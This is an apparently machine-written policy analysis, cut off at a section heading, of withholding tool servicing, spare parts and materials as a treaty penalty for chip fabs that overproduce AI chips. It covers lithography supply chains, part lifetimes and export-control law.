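# Cutting off tool servicing, spare parts and materials as a penalty for chip fabs that exceed AI chip limits

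## AI chip limits and the proposed penalty of cutting off supplies

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A few companies, most of them based outside the fab's country, supply its machines, and the fab continues to depend on suppliers for maintenance, spare parts, software and specialty chemicals. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree to monitor or cap the production of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, in order to slow or halt AI development they consider dangerous. Such a cap needs a way to respond when a fab makes more AI chips than the limit allows. One possible response is a cut-off, in which suppliers withdraw servicing, spare parts, software or materials from a fab that already has its machines, and resume them once the fab complies.

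### How fabs print chips, and who makes the machines

Chipmakers build a circuit on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer a lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines then etch or deposit material to match the pattern. A textbook formula gives the finest detail that a single exposure can print:

d = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k is a factor that engineers can lower only to a certain limit. Finer detail therefore requires a shorter wavelength or a wider cone.

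Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for advanced chips send 193-nanometre light through lenses. Immersion DUV adds a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which widens the cone of light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light, which they steer with mirrors because almost every material absorbs it. A laser produces this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an EUV scanner has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million. ASML of the Netherlands makes all EUV scanners and ships about 90 percent of immersion DUV scanners. After decades of research and investment, no rival matches its machines in both resolution and speed.

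A fab without EUV can still print fine detail through multipatterning, which prints a layer in two, three or four separate exposures. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without any EUV scanners ("7 nanometres" is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer). A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need repeated exposures. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours on each wafer as the Taiwanese market leader, TSMC, does with EUV. It puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, with as few as one chip in five usable. Fabs that rely on multipatterning therefore need a lot of working scanner time for each good chip, so withholding scanner upkeep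 is a natural way to put pressure on them.

Other stages of production are about as concentrated as lithography. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Every proposal to limit AI chips at the factory depends on this concentration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews such measures, points out that equipment controls work only while manufacturing stays concentrated.

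### Proposals to monitor or cap production

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the fullest treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task) until it can be done safely. Their draft would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and require all but small groups of AI chips to be moved into monitored facilities.

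Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body tracks every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any facility it cannot track must stop making AI chips until acceptable monitoring is in place. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, may also limit total annual production. The limit is meant to let states replace ageing chips and expand modestly, without building a stockpile that would help a state reach superintelligence sooner if it later left the treaty. The draft gives no number for the limit and no rule for dividing it among countries or fabs, and without a division no one can tell which fab has exceeded its share.

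The same article also restricts sales of AI chipmaking equipment. A sale between treaty members needs the consent of the whole Council, which weighs the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Sales to buyers outside the treaty face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because an AI chip lasts only a few years, while manufacturing capacity can keep producing chips for many. Their definition of equipment covers machines that fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, and leaves the complete list to an annex. That annex might cover spare parts, but the treaty would probably need new wording to cover engineers' visits or deliveries of chemicals.

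In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory sorted the measures in eight such proposals. Only two include caps on chip production: the draft agreement and a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the rule that production must halt at any fab that inspectors cannot track. They think a halt is feasible because the world has only a handful of relevant fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers. They do not discuss how to halt a fab whose government refuses.

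*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sketches a moratorium on all new AI chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a more permissive scheme called Plan A in 2026. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories under Plan A would register with their government and submit to inspections, much as makers of controlled medicines do in the United States.

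### What the proposals provide for a violator

Under Article XI of the draft agreement, a state that suspects another of cheating can notify it of the concern. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that does not resolve the concern, the first state can go to the Executive Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII defines these to include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes on AI hardware and the physical disabling of facilities. They must be "necessary and proportionate", and except in emergencies, states must first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans.

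This leaves no clear penalty for a fab that exceeds its quota. Article XII applies when credible evidence points to activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. A fab that ran 5 percent over its quota would breach a production limit but would not obviously meet that test, and bombing it would be grossly disproportionate. Sanctions are available, and a ban on servicing could count as a trade restriction, but Scher and colleagues do not mention one. They explicitly call for penalties that are both proportionate and a sufficient deterrent only in Article IX, which covers people and organisations that carry out banned research. The Council also acts by consensus, so on a plain reading either founding member could block a finding against itself.

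The draft does suggest one similar measure as a possible barrier to withdrawal. AI chips would be built with locks that need regular approval from several states, so a departing country's chips would stop working once the others withheld approval. Like cutting off a fab's supplies, this uses continuing dependence as leverage, but it targets the chips rather than the fab that makes them.

Other sources mostly leave the penalty open. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis once a violation is detected, and list the response among the matters "not specified". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) excludes enforcement from its scope. In a talk on the treaty proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher discusses sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. Barnett and colleagues come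 closest to a supply cut-off when they list restrictions on equipment and on materials such as silicon wafers, but these are meant to keep certain actors from getting any AI hardware. Neither the draft agreement nor the July 2026 taxonomy proposes withdrawing service from a fab that overproduces.

Most elements of the proposal come from export-control practice. The American Enterprise Institute recommends that the United States and its allies stop ASML and other firms from servicing immersion DUV scanners already in China. An amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require a licence for servicing equipment at key chip factories. Fortune (2025) reported that the Biden administration had reached a handshake agreement with the Dutch government to limit maintenance in China, but that the Dutch backed away after the 2024 US election. These measures would hold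 an industry back regardless of its later conduct, whereas a treaty penalty has to be conditional, starting with a finding of overproduction and ending with compliance. The penalty would do little to deter a fab that has already lost its suppliers for other reasons.

### Refusing tools, cutting off service, closing a fab

It is easy to run a cut-off together with two other measures that act on the same factories.

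Refusing to sell new tools is a weak penalty for a fab that is already exceeding the limits, because it restricts only future production and the fab can keep using the machines it owns. Those machines can produce a lot. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone, each with a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million wafer exposures a year, and that these scanners could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers.

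Physically shutting a fab ends its output at once. Barnett and colleagues rate this as technically ready, since satellite images and electricity use can confirm that a plant has stopped. The obstacle is getting access to the plant, because either the host government must agree to the closure, which would largely end the dispute, or someone must use sabotage or force.

Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* notes that ASML holds the proprietary knowledge and special instruments needed to service its scanners. ASML can therefore cut off servicing for installed tools without anyone entering the country where the fab stands. The fab would keep running at first, and its output would fall only as machines drifted out of tolerance and stocks of parts and materials ran down. Output might recover if the suppliers returned. A cut-off is therefore gentler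 than a forced closure, but also slower and less certain.

### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that a fab, or the government behind it, weighs what it would gain by cheating against what it would expect to lose. Let G be the gain from overproduction, p the probability that inspectors detect it, and L the present value of the loss that a cut-off would cause, meaning future losses discounted to today. Cheating does not pay if

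p × L > G

This simple form assumes that the violator keeps the extra chips even when caught, and that punishment always follows detection. If suppliers and their governments might not act, the condition becomes p × q × L > G, where q is the violator's estimate of the probability that they will act.

This is a demanding condition, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a fab overproduces for ten months and gains $100 million a month, so G is $1 billion. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, and suppliers then have a 50% chance of carrying out the threat, the loss must exceed $4 billion to deter the fab. If the fab's whole output is worth $400 million a month, a cut-off that stops all production must last more than ten months. A cut-off that removes a quarter of production must last more than forty months, before any discounting.

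Money may also be the wrong unit. SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, already accept costs and scrap rates that would make little commercial sense for TSMC. A government that wants AI chips for strategic reasons may set G far above their market price and cover its fab's losses.

The condition yields three tests for a cut-off. One is speed, or whether output falls before the extra chips have served their purpose. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, a year's delay reduces the present value of the loss by only about 11 percent. But the fab can also keep overproducing during the delay, which matters more. If the fab in the example does so for all twelve months, its gain rises to $2.2 billion and the loss needed to deter it rises to $8.8 billion.

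To be proportionate, the penalty must grow with the size of the violation. If a fab loses all its supplies at the first excess wafer, it has no reason to stop at the second. A blunt cut-off would also disrupt the fab's production of lawful chips. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that abruptly ending ASML's sales or servicing would cut the capacity of China's two main memory makers and raise prices for devices and servers when memory is already scarce.

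The penalty's credibility is the value of q. It depends on whether the companies and governments that control the supplies would withhold them, even though doing so would hurt them too, and on whether the violator believes they would. Even a cut-off that could ruin a fab within weeks would not deter a violator who was sure it would never happen.

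## What fabs need from outside suppliers to keep running

A cut-off can hurt a fab only through things that the fab uses up, wears out or cannot repair itself. How soon it hurts depends on the item. Scanner parts last anywhere from weeks to decades, and one chemical may spoil within a year while another keeps indefinitely in a steel cylinder. The best public evidence is on scanner light sources, because rival laser makers advertise how long their parts last. There is much less evidence on most other parts, and almost none on the stocks of materials that fabs hold.

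### Immersion DUV scanners

An immersion DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which fires thousands of high-voltage discharges a second through a chamber of gas. Each discharge makes argon and fluorine atoms bind for an instant, and they give off 193-nanometre light as they separate. The laser slowly wears out as the discharges erode the electrodes, fluorine attacks the chamber walls, and the ultraviolet light damages the laser's mirrors and prisms. The light must also stay within an extremely narrow band of wavelengths, because a lens focuses different wavelengths at slightly different distances, and a wider band would blur the image on the wafer. The laser's line-narrowing module keeps 95 percent of the light's energy within a band about 0.0003 nanometres wide.

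Laser makers build these machines from modules that an engineer can swap, and they count a module's life in pulses. Gigaphoton's *ArF Light Source targets immersion lithography tools* (2006), an announcement from the Japanese laser maker, listed lifetimes of 20 billion pulses for one chamber, 30 billion for another and 12 billion for two of the mirrors. Cymer, an American laser maker owned by ASML, used to service its immersion lasers every 30 billion pulses. According to Cymer (2017), busy fabs reached that count in seven to eight months, and a redesigned chamber with tougher optics raised the interval to 40 billion. Cymer (2020) put the interval for its next laser at about a year. Gigaphoton has since developed chambers that last up to 80 billion pulses and line-narrowing modules that last up to 110 billion.

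Thirty billion pulses in seven and a half months is 4 billion a month. At that rate, a 40-billion-pulse chamber lasts ten months and an 80-billion-pulse chamber lasts twenty. The laser in a busy fab fires only about a quarter of the time, since nonstop firing at 6,000 pulses a second, a typical top rate for these lasers, would use up 30 billion pulses in 58 days. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which fits the older lasers better than the newest ones. A fab that has bought scanners over many years will own both older and newer lasers.

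Laser modules wear out according to how many pulses they fire, so a fab that overproduces uses them up faster. Multipatterning adds to the wear because each extra exposure requires more pulses. A fab that has lost its supplier can make its modules last longer by printing fewer wafers or by saving its scanners for the most valuable chips. It could also run modules past the recommended replacement interval. Makers set these intervals so that engineers replace parts before the light deteriorates, and an overdue module would probably cause more misprints and sudden stops before it failed for good. There is no public information on how long an overdue module would take to fail.

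Fabs have two established sources for these lasers, Cymer and Gigaphoton. ASML has certified Gigaphoton's GT66A laser for the NXT:2050i, a recent immersion scanner that also takes a Cymer laser. But changing brands on an installed scanner means replacing and requalifying the whole laser, which is much harder than swapping a worn module. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which analyzes a US bill that would restrict servicing, names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese source.

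ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 names the German company Carl Zeiss SMT as its sole supplier of the scanner's lenses, mirrors and illuminators, which shape the light before it reaches the circuit pattern. ASML warns that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Lenses wear slowly. Ultraviolet light alters the glass, and residue can build up on exposed surfaces, especially on the last lens element, which touches the water. Neither company publishes a replacement interval. A fab might go years without needing a new lens, but if one failed, the fab would have no realistic way to replace it without Zeiss.

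The water system depends less on foreign suppliers because a fab purifies its own water. Inside the scanner, a ring-shaped nozzle called the immersion hood keeps the water in place while the wafer moves beneath it. Other equipment removes bubbles from the water and keeps its temperature steady, because a bubble or a warm patch bends the light. Filters clog, seals wear, and residue from the wafer's coating collects on the hood. A fab's own technicians can probably do much of the cleaning, but they need replacement parts that fit ASML's design. There is no public figure for how often those parts need replacing.

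Wafer stages, the moving platforms that carry wafers through the scanner, accelerate hard but must stop within a few nanometres of the right place. Repeatedly loading wafers wears down the tiny pins that hold them flat, and the hoses and cables that follow the stage flex millions of times. Servicing these parts is specialist work. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a support engineer who specialises in positioning, which covers the wafer table, the wafer stage and the stage that carries the pattern. Public documents give no service interval for stages either.

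Lithography scanners need continual calibration because heat and wear keep shifting them out of alignment. This matters most to fabs that rely on multipatterning, because if the second exposure of a layer lands slightly to one side of the first, the gaps between lines come out uneven and the chip may fail. ASML sells measuring machines that check how well layers line up and send corrections to the scanner for each wafer. Software can correct small, regular errors, but it cannot make up for a failing sensor or a worn stage. Engineers then have to fit a new part and align it, sometimes with instruments that only ASML has.

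The rest of a scanner can last for decades. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 scanner in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. ASML has a programme to keep them running until at least 2035, but it reports that electronic parts have gone out of production, suppliers have ended support, and experienced engineers have retired. It has had to redesign circuit boards, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. A fab without ASML's help would face the same work on a much more complicated machine, without being able to ask the original designers.

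### EUV scanners

Fabs with EUV scanners make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a treaty penalty would have to work on those scanners too. The current debate about servicing concerns DUV machines in China. EUV scanners wear faster than DUV machines, mainly because of how they make light.

The energy comes from a carbon dioxide laser, called the drive laser, supplied by the German company Trumpf. A diagram in *Light sources for EUV lithography* (Fomenkov et al., 2017) shows most of the laser below the fab floor, with its beam running up to a vacuum vessel. Inside the vessel, a droplet generator fires tiny drops of molten tin. heise online's *EUV Lithography* explains that the laser hits each drop twice, first to flatten it and then to heat it into a glowing plasma. In the newest commercial machines, this happens 60,000 times a second, according to ASML. The collector, a bowl-shaped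 mirror 650 millimetres across, gathers the plasma's light and focuses it into the rest of the scanner.

The tin therefore explodes right in front of a mirror that must stay almost perfectly clean. A layer of tin one nanometre thick absorbs about 10 percent of EUV light, as van Kampen (2016), in *EUV optics lifetime*, pointed out. The light also bounces off about ten mirrors on its way to the wafer, and the losses multiply. If each of n mirrors loses a fraction x of its reflectivity, the light that still arrives, as a share of what arrived before, is

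(1 − x)ⁿ

If each of 10 mirrors loses 1 percent of its reflectivity, the scanner loses about a tenth of its productivity (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). By van Kampen's figures, a fifth of an atomic layer of tin on each mirror, or about five atomic layers of carbon, is enough to cause this. EUV light makes carbon grow on the mirrors and can oxidise their surfaces.

The collector mirror is damaged most because it faces the plasma directly. Hydrogen flows through the vessel to carry tin away, but some tin still reaches the mirror. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), a report on a talk by an ASML manager, gave a loss of around 0.15 percent per billion pulses on customers' machines. Chen, in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, summarised a later ASML talk that put the loss at 10 percent after 200 billion pulses, or 0.05 percent per billion. At 50,000 pulses a second, 200 billion pulses takes 46 days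 of continuous firing. A newer source firing 60,000 pulses a second would reach the same loss in 39 days if the loss per pulse were the same. There are no public figures for the newest machines, which may well have lower losses.

When an EUV scanner's collector mirror loses 10 percent of its reflectivity, the scanner still works but exposes fewer wafers an hour. The fab has to decide when replacing the collector is worth the downtime. A replacement once took as long as a week. By 2019 it took a little over a day, and ASML was aiming for less than eight hours on its next model. Zeiss makes the collectors. If a fab could no longer get them, its output would fall gradually before its scanners stopped working.

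Droplet generators can stop a machine more abruptly. They lasted about 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 hours by 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse. If each generator lasted 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, a scanner running all year would use eight or nine. On older machines, engineers also had to power down the source to refill the tin, but ASML has since changed this. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reported thousands of hours of reliability tests on the drive laser, droplet generator and vessel of a newer scanner, the NXE:3800E. Generators have probably improved as a result, but no current replacement interval is public.

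The drive laser also has parts that wear out, including a chain of amplifiers that raises its power to as much as 40 kilowatts. Trumpf and ASML do not publish service intervals for it. Pumps, valves and seals must constantly keep air out of the vacuum vessel, because ten micrometres of air at normal pressure absorbs about half of the EUV light, and a tenth of a millimetre would let less than a thousandth through. Whenever engineers open the vessel, they must pump it down again and check it for contamination before production restarts.

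All this affects availability, the share of time a tool is fit to run. In 2019 the worst fifth of EUV scanners had an availability of around 70 percent and the best fifth came close to 85 percent, while DUV scanners exceeded 95 percent. By mid-2021 the range for EUV was 75 to 95 percent, according to Chen. ASML's newest generation, "high-NA" (high numerical aperture) EUV, is having similar early problems, with an availability of 84 percent in July 2026 and a target of 90 percent for the fourth quarter (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). Fabs reached these figures with ASML's engineers and spare parts at hand, and availability would fall from these levels without that support.

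### Engineers, parts deliveries and software

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, many of them field service engineers who maintain and repair its tools inside customers' fabs. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, station full-time staff at fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate tools and swap parts. The night shift gives the day shift a written report of every problem and what the engineers did about it.

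An ASML engineer in Arizona has described how the company responds when a scanner stops. First-line engineers work on the machine while a second-line engineer studies its data remotely and plans the repair. If they cannot fix it, they turn to specialists in the affected module, and then to ASML's regional support network, which includes colleagues in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe. The engineer told ASML that about 95 percent of problems never leave the local team. This suggests that most of the everyday skill is already near the fab, and that a fab could keep much of it by hiring those engineers. But one problem in twenty still needs outside help, and on a large fleet of scanners such problems would soon accumulate. The figure also comes from a team with full access to parts and documents, so it is weak evidence of how the same people would manage without them.

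ASML uses remote diagnostics to predict failures and plan maintenance around the customer's production schedule, drawing on data from more than 100,000 actuators and sensors in its scanners. If ASML stopped looking at this data, the fab would lose the comparison with thousands of similar machines elsewhere, which is how a supplier can recognise a rare fault. The fab would still have the machine's own alarms and its staff's experience in reading them. ASML says complex machines such as EUV scanners still rely heavily on human expertise, despite its growing use of AI for diagnosis.

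ASML meets more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours, helped by stores close to its customers. A scanner that is down can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute; at €2,000 a minute, one day comes to €2.9 million. With next-day delivery, a fab has little commercial reason to keep its own stock of expensive modules, so a cut-off without warning would catch an ordinary fab with few spares, though a fab that expected one could stockpile them.

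Fabs also send worn parts back to suppliers. ASML reuses 90 percent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, often after repairing them. A cut-off would end these returns, and the fab would accumulate broken modules that the supplier's repair centres could have restored. ASML has been moving repairs closer to customers to save time. If a repair centre is in the same country as the fab, it might still be able to do some repairs after a cut-off, at least until it ran out of components.

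A scanner also depends on software. ASML sells programs that calculate corrections for each exposure and programs that simulate how a pattern will print, so that designers can adjust it beforehand. Customers download software tools and current manuals from a secure website. A fab that was cut off could keep using its installed software for as long as the licence and the machine allowed, but it would miss bug fixes and new features. The contracts that determine whether a lapsed licence would stop a scanner are not public. Suppliers do tie hardware to service contracts. Cymer, for example, offered its 40-billion-pulse upgrade only to customers in its service programme.

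Fabs can do some of the servicing themselves. At centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, ASML trains its customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain scanners. Its *Strategic report* lists as a risk to ASML's income that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find other suppliers for it. Servicing and upgrading the machines it has sold that are still in use brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. This was a quarter of ASML's total sales.

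Observers disagree about whether fabs would run out of skilled engineers or spare parts first. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a US House subcommittee that China likely could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's servicing. ChinaTalk thinks engineers are the smaller problem, since ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of them locally, and that fabs would struggle more to replenish parts. It also reports that some experts expect the tools to be inoperable within a year. The published evidence favours ChinaTalk's emphasis on parts. Laser modules have a known lifespan and few companies make them. Former ASML engineers would still know how to replace a worn-out chamber, but they would need a new one to install.

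### Etch, deposition and inspection tools

By McGuire's count, five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. McGuire also credits them with the entire market for the most advanced lithography tools and for all inspection tools, which is somewhat overstated, since ASML names Nikon and Canon as competitors in DUV lithography. Even so, a fab that lost all five suppliers could not replace most of its equipment with tools of the same quality.

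Etching tools, which Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials dominate, wear out their own parts in normal use. They fill a chamber with plasma, an electrically charged gas that eats away exposed material but also attacks the rings, liners and plates inside the chamber. Residue builds up on the walls until flakes fall onto wafers, so technicians have to open the chamber regularly, clean it and replace the eroded parts. Deposition tools from the same companies lay down thin films, which coat the chamber as well as the wafer. Both kinds of machine also need working vacuum pumps, power generators and gas valves. How often a chamber needs servicing depends on the recipe, because an aggressive etch through a thick layer wears it much faster than a gentle one. Toolmakers share service intervals with customers, but no representative figure is public.

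Losing a supplier probably hurts a fab less in etching and deposition than in lithography. A fab has many chambers for these steps, so when one fails it can shift work to others or take parts from one machine to keep the rest running. Rings and liners are also easier to copy than a Zeiss lens, and according to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require. But Chinese toolmakers would struggle to replace whole fleets quickly.

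Inspection tools, KLA's speciality, measure wafers and look for defects. They need replacement light sources, regular calibration and software updates. A fab can make chips without inspection tools for a while, but process drift that they would have caught within hours might ruin weeks of production before anyone noticed, since a wafer takes months to pass through the fab. Each wafer would yield fewer working chips, and for a fab that already throws away most of its output, this could matter more than a stopped machine.

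### Chemicals, gases and masks

A fab can put off repairing a tool, but if it runs out of a critical chemical, it has to stop the step that uses it. How soon that happens depends on how much the fab has in stock and on the chemical's shelf life. Fabs treat their stock levels as commercial secrets, and suppliers usually agree on shelf life and storage conditions with each customer, so most of the times given below are rough estimates.

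Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a scanner prints its pattern, is probably the most vulnerable material. In a modern resist, light releases a little acid, which changes how easily the coating dissolves when it is baked. A developer liquid then washes away the soluble parts to leave the pattern. This sensitive chemistry also makes resist perishable, because its components slowly react or clump into particles in the bottle. Suppliers commonly give it a shelf life of six months to a year in cold storage. Five Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical) make most of the resist for advanced DUV lithography and nearly all of it for EUV. To switch brands, a fab has to adjust exposure, baking and etching and then show that the chips still work, which can take many months. Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports to South Korea covered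 EUV resist and high-purity hydrogen fluoride.

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride, which dissolves silicon dioxide, to clean wafers and strip unwanted layers. The acid must be extremely pure, because metal traces of a few parts per trillion can ruin a chip. It does not spoil as resist does, but it slowly picks up impurities from its container, and safety rules limit how much a site can hold because it is corrosive and toxic. The Japanese firms Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical long led the market for the purest grades, but producers in South Korea, Taiwan and China have since entered it. China also mines most of the world's fluorspar, the mineral used to make the acid. A cut-off of hydrogen fluoride would therefore disrupt a Chinese fab less than one in a country without its own producers.

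Precursors are the compounds from which deposition tools build thin films. A fab uses dozens of them, from common silicon gases to metal compounds that break down in heat or moist air. Important suppliers include Merck of Germany, Air Liquide of France, Entegris of the United States and Adeka of Japan, and for some compounds a given fab has qualified only one or two suppliers. The compounds differ too much for one shelf-life figure to cover them all. A supplier coalition would have to look for the few that are both hard to make and hard to store, and public sources do not identify them.

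Neon gives a government much less leverage. More than 96 percent of the gas in a DUV laser is neon, with small amounts of argon and fluorine. Fabs have to replace this gas regularly because the laser's discharges contaminate it and use up the fluorine. One older series of lasers needed a refill every billion pulses, or about once a week at 4 billion pulses a month. Ukraine was a major source of neon, and prices jumped after the conflict there began in 2014. Laser makers responded by reducing gas use. Gigaphoton built a recycling system that saved about 92 percent of the neon in an ArF laser, and a helium-free design that saved 80,000 litres of helium per laser each year. Fabs can also stockpile neon years in advance because it doesn't degrade, and China now produces large amounts as a by-product of its steel industry. The fluorine mixtures are harder to store because fluorine reacts with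 its container, but a laser needs only small quantities.

A mask is the plate that carries the circuit pattern for one layer of a chip, and a mask blank is that plate before it has a pattern. EUV blanks are extremely hard to make because they need dozens of mirror layers with almost no defects. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all of them. Withholding blanks would mainly block new designs, because a fab that is overproducing an existing chip already has its masks and can keep printing with them until they wear out or are damaged. Blanks also keep well in sealed containers, so withholding them would be slow to affect overproduction, although it could hurt a chip designer who needs a new model every year.

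Pellicles are thin transparent membranes that keep dust off the mask. A particle on a bare mask can print the same defect onto every chip. In 2019 EUV scanners were approaching one particle for every 10,000 exposures, and some customers could not accept even that. The EUV pellicles of the time slowed production because they let through only 83 percent of the light, against a goal of at least 90 percent. Maas and colleagues described improved materials for more powerful light sources. Outside companies make the pellicles, and Mitsui Chemicals of Japan is the main producer. Heat from the light gradually weakens the membrane. A fab that ran out could still print without pellicles and inspect its masks more often, but it would have to scrap more chips. Large chips such as AI processors would be affected most because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

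### How the items compare

Withholding an item works best as a penalty when few companies make it, fabs run out of it soon, it keeps poorly in storage, and it has no ready substitute. Photoresist comes closest to meeting these criteria among the materials, and EUV source parts come closest among the machine parts. For a fab that has only DUV scanners, the effect of withholding laser modules is the easiest to predict, because their pulse counts show roughly when each one will need replacing. Zeiss optics have the fewest alternatives of all, but they wear too slowly for a cut-off to hurt a fab soon.

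The table assumes an ordinary fab that had no warning and holds no special stockpile. Times not based on a published interval are judgements from the evidence above.

| Item | Supplier concentration | Time until shortage | Ease of storage | Ease of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV laser modules | Very high: Cymer and Gigaphoton | Up to about a year, depending on the pulses left | Fairly good for sealed modules | Hard; a Chinese laser maker is a possible source |
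| DUV optics | Single source: Zeiss | Probably years; no public interval | Good, but spares are costly | Very hard |
| DUV stages, sensors and immersion hood | Very high: ASML and its suppliers | No public interval; failures are irregular | Good for most parts | Hard for precise parts, easier for seals and filters |
| EUV droplet generators | Very high: ASML | About six weeks on 2019 figures; probably longer now | No public figure | Very hard |
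| EUV collectors | Single source: Zeiss | Output falls about 10 percent in six to seven weeks of nonstop firing, on 2021 figures | Good if kept clean | Very hard |
| Service engineers and remote support | High, but many engineers live near the fab | Immediate for remote help; slower for everyday skills | Manuals and training keep for years | Moderate for routine work, hard for rare faults |
| Etch and deposition parts | High: Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Probably weeks to months; no public interval | Good | Moderate |
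| Inspection tool parts and support | High, with KLA in the lead | No public interval | Good for parts; software ages | Hard for advanced tools |
| Photoresist | Very high: five Japanese companies | Probably months; stocks are secret | Poor: commonly six months to a year in cold storage | Hard; a new resist needs long testing |
| High-purity hydrogen fluoride | Moderate and falling | Probably weeks to months; stocks are secret | Limited by safety and purity | Moderate; easier in China |
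| Precursors | Varies; very high for some compounds | No general figure | Varies from poor to good | Varies |
| Neon | Moderate; China is a large producer | Depends on stocks; recycling stretches them | Very good | Easy to buy elsewhere, hard to replace with another gas |
| EUV mask blanks | Very high: Hoya and AGC | Late for existing designs, sooner for new ones | Good | Very hard |
| EUV pellicles | Very high: mainly Mitsui Chemicals | No public interval | Fairly good, though fragile | A fab can run without them and accept more defects |

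## How governments and suppliers can stop the supplies

Suppliers earn money from servicing fabs, so most will continue until a government forbids it. Governments can forbid it through export-control law, which covers goods, software and technical knowledge. US law also covers what Americans do abroad. A treaty cut-off would probably rely on the same laws that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have been applying to Chinese fabs.

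### US rules on people, companies and products

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published a rule that restricts people as well as goods. A "US person" needs a licence to ship items to an advanced Chinese fab, help someone else ship them, or service items there, even if the items contain nothing American. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. A fab counts as advanced if it makes logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or working memory at 18 nanometres or below. The restrictions on US persons took effect within five days, and American toolmakers quickly began withdrawing staff.

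This rule barely restricts ASML. It never applied to ASML's Dutch or Chinese engineers in Shanghai, and in October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in close allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, leaving those countries' governments to regulate the companies.

The Entity List restricts supplies to named customers. Anyone, in any country, needs a licence to send a listed company items covered by US export law. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. A listing can stop some supplies and let others through. For SMIC, BIS presumed denial only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and judged other applications case by case.

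US law can cover a foreign-made part under either of two tests. Under the first, a foreign product going to China is normally covered if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. The second, the foreign direct product rule, covers items made with American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was made with them. In December 2024 BIS extended this rule to many foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American technology, as almost every modern tool does. But BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries with their own controls, so the most important foreign suppliers are still subject mainly to their own governments' controls.

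### Dutch and Japanese licences, and what ASML may still do

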